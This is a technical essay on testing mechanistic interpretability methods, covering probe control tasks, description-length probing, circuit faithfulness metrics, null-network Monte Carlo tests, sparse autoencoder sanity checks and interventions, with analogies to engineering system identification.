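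In an invented example, a 4-parameter model has a squared error of 1.00 and a 10-parameter model has 0.95:

| Criterion | N = 200, 4 parameters | N = 200, 10 parameters | N = 2,000, 4 parameters | N = 2,000, 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akaike | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.004 | −0.041 |
| Final prediction error | 1.041 | 1.050 | 1.004 | 0.960 |
| Bayesian | 1.106 | 1.202 | 1.015 | 0.986 |

With 200 measurements, the smaller model scores better on all three criteria. Adding six useless parameters would lower the fitting error by about 3 per cent, so a fall of 5 per cent is weak evidence that the six extra parameters are useful. With 2,000 measurements, six useless parameters would lower the error by only 0.3 per cent, and the larger model scores better on all three criteria.

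A hypothesis test gives the same answer here. If V1 is the error of the smaller model and V2 that of the larger one, the usual statistic is

N · (V1 − V2) / V2

If the extra parameters are useless, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters. With six extra parameters, it would then exceed 12.6 only 5 per cent of the time. In the example, it is 10.5 with 200 measurements and 105 with 2,000.

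### When data are almost free

All of these penalties shrink as N grows. With a million recorded outputs, a thousand extra parameters are justified under Akaike's criterion if they reduce the squared error by 0.2 per cent, and under the Bayesian criterion if they reduce it by about 1.4 per cent. Pelckmans recommends held-out data over any formula when data are plentiful, but held-out data do not limit complexity much either, because a network's outputs contain no noise to overfit and the largest candidate, a copy of the network, has zero error on every input.

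The limit on a surrogate's size has to come from its purpose. If a person is supposed to follow the explanation, the limit is what that person can follow, perhaps a formula with ten terms. If the claim is that two attention heads carry out a behaviour, the surrogate's order is two, and the researcher reports how much error remains at that size. It is best to set the limit before fitting, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can pick a size that makes almost any result look good.

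The type of term matters as well as the number. For the toy network f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, the best fits are:

| Terms in the surrogate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant only | 5 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 |
| x1 and x1·x2 | 0 |

A researcher who adds linear terms one at a time will stop at x1, because adding x2 does not reduce the error. The last two surrogates each have two coefficients, so a penalty on the number of parameters is the same for both. The error may stop falling only because the search is adding the wrong kind of term. The researcher can check for this with a flexible model error model before settling on an order.

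### Control tasks for probes

The order of a probe is the flexibility of its classifier. A flexible probe can score well by memorizing which words are usually nouns, even if the network does not represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this capacity to memorize. They used ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector based on its context, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has.

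For comparison, they built a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps that tag the same in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adjective. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

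| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points over the linear one on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones. It could therefore have memorized the real tags, though this does not prove that it did. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced accuracy on the real tags, so the usual probes of the time were far larger than the task required. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way of limiting probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

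Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer represented grammar no better.

The simplest probe is not always the right one, however. In finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a probe with two hidden layers reached 92.8 per cent accuracy after tuning for selectivity, against 91.0 for the best-tuned probe without hidden layers. A survey of superposition by Shi, Li and colleagues describes a case where the gap is much wider. Suppose a network stores two rarely active features in a single number, h = f1 − f2. When only one is active, ReLU(h) recovers f1 and ReLU(−h) recovers f2. Every linear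 probe, however, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Paying for the probe in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, penalize the probe's complexity instead of fixing its size. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender uses a probe's predictions to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log2(p) bits, which is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0.15 bits at 90 per cent. The receiver does not have the probe, so the total number of bits must also account for the probe's complexity.

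Their online code does this without sending the probe:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels at the full price of log2(K) bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block with that probe. Both sides then retrain on everything sent, and repeat this until they reach the end of the data.

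With t1 labels in the opening block, the total length is

L = t1·log2(K) − Σ log2 p(next block, using the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

A pattern that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. The other version, the variational code, charges for the weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) + average cost of the labels under β

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The sender needs only a few bits to describe a weight that can be left imprecise.

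Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a two-hidden-layer probe. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors before any context enters.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at this layer, and accuracy ranked the two sets of tags in the wrong order for eight of them, while code length never did. Code length also ranked layers 1 and 2 the same way for every random seed, but accuracy did not.

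The variational code removes neurons that add more bits to the description of the probe than they save in encoding the labels. A probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and was trained on layer 1 kept 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Training therefore determines the order of the probe, much as the Bayesian criterion does for an engineer. The code length in bits depends on the number of examples and labels, so it can only be compared between probes on the same data.

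### Controls in current use

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but they describe the control task as assigning random labels to inputs. In Hewitt and Liang's design, each word is assigned one random label, which stays the same in new sentences. If each example had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new examples, and even a huge probe would look selective.

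A control can be designed around the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning recovers the right answer. Patching works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot explain their whole score.

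*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between texts, with ten permutations across three model seeds. On the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the shuffled labels stay within 0.2 points of the 50 per cent baseline, while probes trained on the real labels reach at least 99.97 per cent. If the accuracies come from held-out texts, this control mostly rules out position effects and leaks between training and test data. It would then be a weak test of memorization, because memorizing the shuffled labels would not help a probe predict the labels of new texts.

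Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reads out a property by prompting the language model instead of using a separate classifier. It reports that the method was 74.5 per cent accurate on random word tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a random task. A probe looks up the random tags from word identities, which come from the network.

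### Faithfulness against circuit size

For a circuit, the order is the share of the network's components or connections that it keeps. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluate a whole series of circuits instead of one. A method ranks all components by importance, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. Components outside the circuit take their values from a fixed alternative prompt. For each size k, the benchmark calculates the normalized faithfulness f(k), which is 0 when everything is ablated and 1 for the full network. Two areas summarize the curve:

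CPR = area under f(k)

CMD = area between f(k) and 1

Mueller and colleagues introduced two metrics because earlier work had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the network's, so 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 3 at every size up to half the network, and their faithfulness then falls linearly to 1. The method's CPR is 2.5, which looks excellent compared with 1.0 for a perfect match. But its CMD is 1.5, which is worse than random. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, because their faithfulness stays near 0 until they contain about half the network and then rises to 1.

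The benchmark covers four tasks, including indirect object identification, and four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The best of the original methods was a version of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value. Its CMD was 0.03 on indirect object identification in GPT-2. Measuring the exact effect of replacing each connection did slightly better there, at 0.02, but much worse on Qwen 2.5, at 0.49. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slower method, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not add up to the effect of replacing many at once.

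*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition using the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised the CPR on GPT-2's indirect object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another drew repeated samples from the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Its CMD scores were especially good, such as 0.02 on the same task.

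The team with the CPR of 2.43 also has a CMD of 0.03 on that task. A single series of circuits cannot produce both scores, because the area between the curve and 1 (CMD) must be at least the difference between the area under the curve (CPR) and 1, which is 1.43 here. The two scores must therefore come from different circuits, so together they are not evidence that one explanation is both strong and faithful.

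Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, report the highest average CPR on the benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method picks a random circuit size at each training step, ablates every component ranked below the cutoff, and adjusts the ranking to strengthen the preference for the right answer. By the same arithmetic, an average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6. The method may be very good at finding components that promote the right answer, but the circuits it produces imitate the network poorly.

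Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others. They also object that CPR weights sizes on a linear scale, so sizes from 50 to 100 per cent make up half of the score. A random ranking gets about 0.25 from that range alone. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

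Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compared a rival method with the released Matryoshka circuits, which consisted of whole components, on the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task. The average CMD works out at about 0.24 for the rival and 0.92 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, mostly because its faithfulness overshot 1. But its faithfulness also rose at smaller circuit sizes than the rival's, so it still led on a logarithmic score that caps faithfulness at 1.

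Capping the score can change which of two rankings comes out ahead. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3 1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while a second stayed at zero faithfulness up to about 1 per cent of the network and then overshot 1. The second ranking does better on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and narrowly better on CMD, but the first does better on the capped score, 0.76 to 0.59. However, the cap also makes a circuit with a faithfulness of 5 count as perfect. Publishing the faithfulness curve avoids relying on one summary and lets readers find the smallest circuit size at which faithfulness comes close to 1 and stays there.

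### Is every part of the circuit needed?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such questions into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from networks that other researchers had compiled from known programs. The other four came from trained transformers and handle induction, indirect objects, comparing years ("greater than") and completing the documentation of computer code ("docstring"). Three of the tests are strict:

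- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the network should be about equally likely to do better than the other. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues allow the probability to differ from one half by 0.1.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out what an irrelevant connection does, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new connections and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. A real connection passes unless the data show that its effect falls short of the top tenth of these changes, with a correction for testing many connections.

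| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater than | fail | fail | fail |

The greater-than and indirect object circuits are far from minimal. One can remove about half of the connections in the first, and about a fifth of those in the second, with little loss of faithfulness.

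The equivalence test is harder to interpret because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest passes, while one that scores 0.001 too low on every prompt fails. A circuit can also pass because there is too little data to detect a difference, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

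Two flexible tests compare the published circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits of a chosen size. The indirect object and greater-than circuits passed against random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against those containing 30 per cent. So these circuits are far from arbitrary, even where they fail the strict tests. A circuit passes the necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but the docstring circuit failed when they could include parts of the published one.

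The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it can miss components that are superfluous only as a group. Niels and Iván, in a post on the forum LessWrong, construct a network in which component A does the whole task and two other components always output +1 and −1. These two cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing either one ruins the output. The test therefore counts all three components as necessary, although A alone is enough. If the researcher treats the cancelling pair as a single component, the test counts it as superfluous, so the result depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Engineers treat a similar cancellation between two factors of a fitted model as a sign that the model's order is too high. A researcher can catch some of these cases by removing groups of components, though the number of groups grows too fast to try them all. One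 behaviour may also have several minimal circuits.

### Two orders in a sparse dictionary

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder has two separate orders, its width (the number of features in its dictionary) and the number of features active on a typical token. Raising either one far enough removes the reconstruction error. A dictionary with one entry for every recorded activation reconstructs each of them with a single active feature, but it is only a lookup table. A dictionary that lists the neurons also reconstructs everything, with all of them active, but it explains nothing new.

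The two orders also cost a reader different amounts. As a rough calculation in the spirit of description length, consider the bits needed to state which features are active on one token:

| Width | Active features | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 50 | 486 |
| 32,768 | 50 | 536 |
| 16,384 | 100 | 875 |

Doubling the dictionary's width adds about one bit per active feature to the description, while doubling the number of active features nearly doubles its length. A dictionary twice as wide also has twice as many entries to interpret and needs more training data. The 10-million-feature transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer model trained on only about 300 tokens per feature, so the assumption that data are almost unlimited does not hold for the rarer features.

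A wider dictionary does not always capture more of the network's own features. Shi, Li and colleagues warn that a dictionary can score well while splitting one feature into several entries. A feature for French place names might become separate features for cities, rivers and villages, which is an improvement only if the network treats them differently. They also describe sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting points. Good scores at a given width are therefore weak evidence that the width is right.

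A second part of the MIB benchmark tests whether autoencoder features are better units than neurons. The researcher names a variable that the network should compute, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and selects the features or neurons thought to carry it. The benchmark copies their values from one prompt to another and counts how often the output changes as predicted. For the answer's position in Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, the rate was 79 per cent for directions trained for the variable, 56 per cent for selected neurons and 48 per cent for selected autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than neurons. They used publicly available autoencoders, so ones with a different width or number of active features might do better.

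To compare two dictionaries fairly, a researcher has to fix either the width or the number of active features and vary the other. If a dictionary with a million features and 100 active beats one with 32,000 features and 50 active, the result does not show which change helped. Measuring the free-run error across a small grid of widths and active counts would separate the two effects. Which part of the grid matters depends on the claim. Explaining a single answer requires few active features, while cataloguing what a network represents requires enough width to include rare concepts.

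## Running the method on networks whose answer is known

Engineers often test an identification method on a simulated plant before relying on it, because they wrote the plant's equations and so know the right answer. Douma and colleagues could expose the flaw in the standard residual test only because they had built the plant.

Interpretability researchers can similarly test a method on null networks and constructed networks. A null network lacks the mechanism in question, usually because its weights are random, so a method that finds the mechanism there has failed. A constructed network has a known computation built into it, which the method should find.

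### A dead salmon and twenty null networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis identified parts of its brain as significantly related to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and reproduces the effect in BERT, a Google language model, with random weights. Some of the random network's activation patterns correlated significantly, at the usual 5 per cent level, with whether a film review was positive. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations. The correction does not help when a random network also shows an effect that is far too large to be chance.

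The paper's remedy is to run the whole method on B null networks as well as on the trained one. If T is a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, then

p = (1 + number of null networks whose T is at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were just another random network, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 20 null networks, it would come first by chance once in 21 times, so beating all 20 gives p = 1/21, or 0.048, just below 5 per cent. If one null network does at least as well, p rises to 0.095. With 100 null networks, p stays below 5 per cent even if four do at least as well.

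Twenty null networks are enough for one test at the 5 per cent significance level, but a researcher who tests twelve layers and divides the 5 per cent equally among them needs at least 239. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) made twelve comparisons of how well different networks match recordings of human brain activity. On one benchmark, networks trained on simple stories beat random ones with a p-value of 0.018. Correcting for the twelve tests raised this to 0.145, and no comparison with random networks remained significant.

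A single random control can mislead. As a control, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off randomly chosen attention heads in the language model Pythia 1B. The first random set scored 36 per cent, against a baseline of 4 per cent, but eight further sets averaged 8 per cent.

The null runs must also repeat every choice the researcher made on the real data. A researcher who reports the best of 24 layers must pick the best layer of each null network too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this rule with 99 sets of shuffled labels, using the same search limits and thresholds each time. No shuffled run matched the real one, so p was 0.01. The paper notes that this does not prove that the mechanism it found is the only one.

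### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. It scores every probe on examples outside the probe's training set.

For sentiment, the probe had to classify 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over each sentence. It did much better than chance at every layer, but its accuracy was never significantly different from its accuracy on the same layer of a fully random BERT. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "terrible" indicates a negative review. The gap between the trained and random networks grew in the later layers, and might be significant with more sentences. The probe's accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though it may well do so.

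The part-of-speech probes classified individual words in 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only those layers beat the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from word identity, the shortcut that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure.

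For geography, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The null networks kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) but had random weights in every later layer. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared, or share of variance explained, of about 0.45. Passing them through the random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer.

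The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers the difference was certainly real, at about 25 times the spread among null networks, but it was still small because that spread was tiny. Most of what looks like a map of the world was already in the embeddings.

### What each null rules out

A random network is not empty, because it passes on structure from its input. Suppose two hidden neurons have the random weights

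a = 0.3·x1 − 0.8·x2, b = 0.5·x1 + 0.4·x2

A linear probe can recover x1 exactly as (0.4·a + 0.8·b)/0.52, although nobody trained the neurons to represent x1. Nonlinear layers lose some information, but a probe often still works.

The right null therefore depends on the claim:

| Null | What it preserves | Explanation that a better score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | The text and architecture alone produce the result |
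| Random layers, trained embeddings | The same, plus the trained token vectors | The result was already in the embeddings |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would do as well as the neurons |
| Labels shuffled | The activations themselves | The probe would do as well on arbitrary labels |

Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons but not for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can read rotated activations just as accurately as the originals.

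Training a probe on shuffled labels tests the probe without changing the network. *To See or To Please* (2026) trained probes to detect whether models that process both images and text had received the full image. These probes were at least 99 per cent accurate, while probes trained on random labels were about 48 per cent accurate. However, probes on an untrained model would probably also score nearly perfectly, because different inputs produce different activations.

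### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and variance.

Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. It then used only the description to judge which marked tokens in other examples activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a fresh random vector for every occurrence of every token, and the score fell almost to chance. In the smallest models, the random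 networks scored lower than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In trained networks the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low, so most features responded to only one token or a few. Such a feature, for example one that responds only to the word "span", is easy to describe and predict.

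Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* mostly accepted the result but doubted that it should change many minds. One pointed out that in 2023 Anthropic found many single-token features in a random one-layer network but could not make sense of most of the other features. Another would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse than those from real ones. A third was not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of features of the model.

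Heap and colleagues' result is mainly a problem for the score, which rewards single-token features that appear even without training. They do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing more from a trained network than from a random one. Comparing trained and random networks only on features that respond to many different tokens would be more informative.

Some methods come close to passing the check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's raw dimensions, without training an autoencoder. It found none of its 175 target features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between the input vectors. However, it used only one random copy of each model, so the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value for each model is 0.5.

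*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomized autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on the quality of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

The baseline that most closely matched the autoencoders in reconstruction and description quality started with random feature directions and required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. It could still learn a good deal under this constraint. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's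 high scores are therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than they would be if the directions had stayed fixed.

### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data, much as an engineer would test a method on a simulated plant. They generated vectors of 100 numbers, with each vector a weighted sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They then gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

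When all the directions were equally common, three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each vector, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably true of real networks, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

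Explained variance alone would not have distinguished the four types in the second experiment. However, the simulated activations were sums of a few independent directions, so TopK's advantage may not carry over to real activations if they have a different structure.

### Transformers with a built-in circuit

To test a circuit-finding method, researchers need a whole network whose computation is known. A compiler called Tracr can produce one from a short program, but the result is very unlike a trained network. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several features in the same neurons.

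*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains more realistic networks trained to follow such programs. It has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. The training relies on swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a program for the toy network first calculates m = x1·x2 and then outputs 2·x1 + m. On the input (1, 1) it outputs 3. Replacing m with its value on the input (1, −1), which is −1, changes the output to 1. The researcher assigns one component of the network to m, replaces that component's activation on (1, 1) with its activation on (1, −1), and trains the network to output 1 as well.

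With this procedure alone, components with no assigned role can still influence the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of those components too and penalize any change in the output. They train until the network passes both kinds of swap every time on validation data. Even then, the built-in circuit does not fully account for the output under every test. Setting the unassigned components to zero changes the output, probably because training allows them to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes.

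Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p about 0.0004). Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not shown which of the two was better. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

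### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search method can find a good circuit but discard it because a worse one gets a better faithfulness score. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 14 tasks. Ten used InterpBench networks. The other four used ordinarily trained language models with published circuits for tasks involving indirect objects, year comparisons, code documentation and acronyms.

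They replaced part of each known or published circuit, from a single component to 75 per cent of the circuit, with the same number of components from outside it. They ranked the resulting circuits by KL divergence from the full network on 100 prompts. On 100 other prompts they measured behaviour, usually as the share of answers on which the circuit agreed with the network. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the lower divergence has the worse behaviour.

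When activations from other prompts replaced the excluded ones, the score misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits in the trained models, and between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent in the InterpBench networks. In the trained models, the median loss from following the score was 1 percentage point, or about three of the 300 answers produced by running each prompt with three different substitutes. Differences that small could easily reverse on new prompts, but 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points.

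Geng and colleagues then compared circuits of equal size that four automatic methods had found:

| Substitute for excluded activations | Pairs misranked, trained models | Pairs misranked, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs, so the zero-ablation score is not much better than chance for the trained models. Part of the disagreement arises because the behaviour test always used values from other prompts. A score based on zeros measures something different, as Miller and colleagues had found for the indirect object circuit.

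Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement activations, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full network. To test this, for each of 100 misranked pairs they restored the network's real activations on some of the excluded connections. For 96 pairs, they found a set of connections where this corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 random sets for each pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one.

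The InterpBench results also show the limits of judging circuits by behaviour. The built-in circuits agreed with their networks on 97.3 to 100 per cent of answers. On all ten tasks, the circuits found by attribution patching with averaged gradients agreed at least as often on average, although at most one of them per task could be identical to the built-in circuit. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested behaviour, not the identity of the mechanism.

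### From small networks to large ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This is plausible, since each small network performs a single task and has a clean boundary between the circuit and the rest. But a method can also fail because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in theirs, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and this may explain why ordinary attribution patching did badly on them. A version of attribution patching did well on the ordinary language models in the MIB benchmark.

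Success on a small network is even weaker evidence. Training with swaps removes the backup paths that make circuits in language models hard to isolate, and a network with one task is unlikely to store many features in the same neurons. Misranking rates are higher in trained models, which is consistent with this concern, but the two groups also differ in their tasks and candidate circuits.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on both kinds of network. They gave AI agents the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks and asked them to explain what each of the 163 components does. The best agent chose the right role from a list of five for 79 per cent of components, whereas always choosing the most common role would have scored 44 per cent. The best score for written descriptions was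 only 0.59 out of 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in a published Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one circuit, and the explanations were judged against an earlier analysis by human researchers. The agents may also have seen that analysis in their training data, a risk Khan and colleagues had avoided by using the InterpBench programs.

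## Changing the network and checking the predicted effect

As the InterpBench circuits showed, we can't tell how a network computes its outputs just by matching them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this a general objection to replacement models, arguing that a transcoder's outputs may always match the original's even if its readable parts correspond to nothing in the network.

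Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as a better standard. In their example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This answer came from the original network, so a surrogate that misdescribed the network would probably have predicted an effect that never appeared. Šekrst and Geld add that the test still uses the transcoder's features, so it is not fully independent of the surrogate.

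In the toy network f = 2·x1 + x1·x2, changing x2 from 1 to −1 while holding x1 at 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1. The surrogate 2·x1 predicts no change, so it is wrong about the effect of x2. Distinguishing the network's two possible wirings requires changing something inside it. On the input (1, 1), setting both hidden neurons to zero lowers the output to 1 if they detect agreement between x1 and x2, but leaves it at 3 if they detect disagreement.

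### Models under feedback

Engineers face a milder form of this problem when a controller sets the plant's input. A thermostat raises the heater's power when the water cools, so the output (temperature) affects later inputs (power). Engineers call measurements made under such feedback "closed-loop data". In such data, the power may be highest when the water is coldest, so a simple correlation could suggest that heating cools the water.

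Even a model that predicts closed-loop data perfectly can be wrong about the plant. Suppose the plant is

y(t) = 0.9·y(t−1) + 0.5·u(t−1) + e(t)

and the controller always sets u(t) = −y(t). The recorded output then follows y(t) = 0.4·y(t−1) + e(t), because 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Any model whose two coefficients also differ by 0.4 makes the same predictions. The models come apart when the engineer installs a gentler controller, u(t) = −0.2·y(t):

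| | Coefficients of y and u | Share of y carried to the next step, old controller | Share carried, new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model A | 1.4 and 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 0.4 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Model A predicts that disturbances will grow without limit, and model B predicts that they will die out much faster than they do. More data recorded under the old controller would not have exposed either error. The engineer can add to the input a test signal that does not depend on the output, or record the plant under more than one controller. It is also wise to validate the model under the controller that will be in use.

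A researcher who only observes a network's normal operation has a similar problem, because each activation depends on earlier ones and many always change together. Intervening on one activation serves the same purpose as the engineer's test signal.

### Comparing predicted and actual changes

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a change, such as switching off a feature, and calculate from the surrogate how later activations and the output should respond.
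2. Make the same change in the original network.
3. Compare the two responses in direction and size, and check how many layers the agreement lasts.

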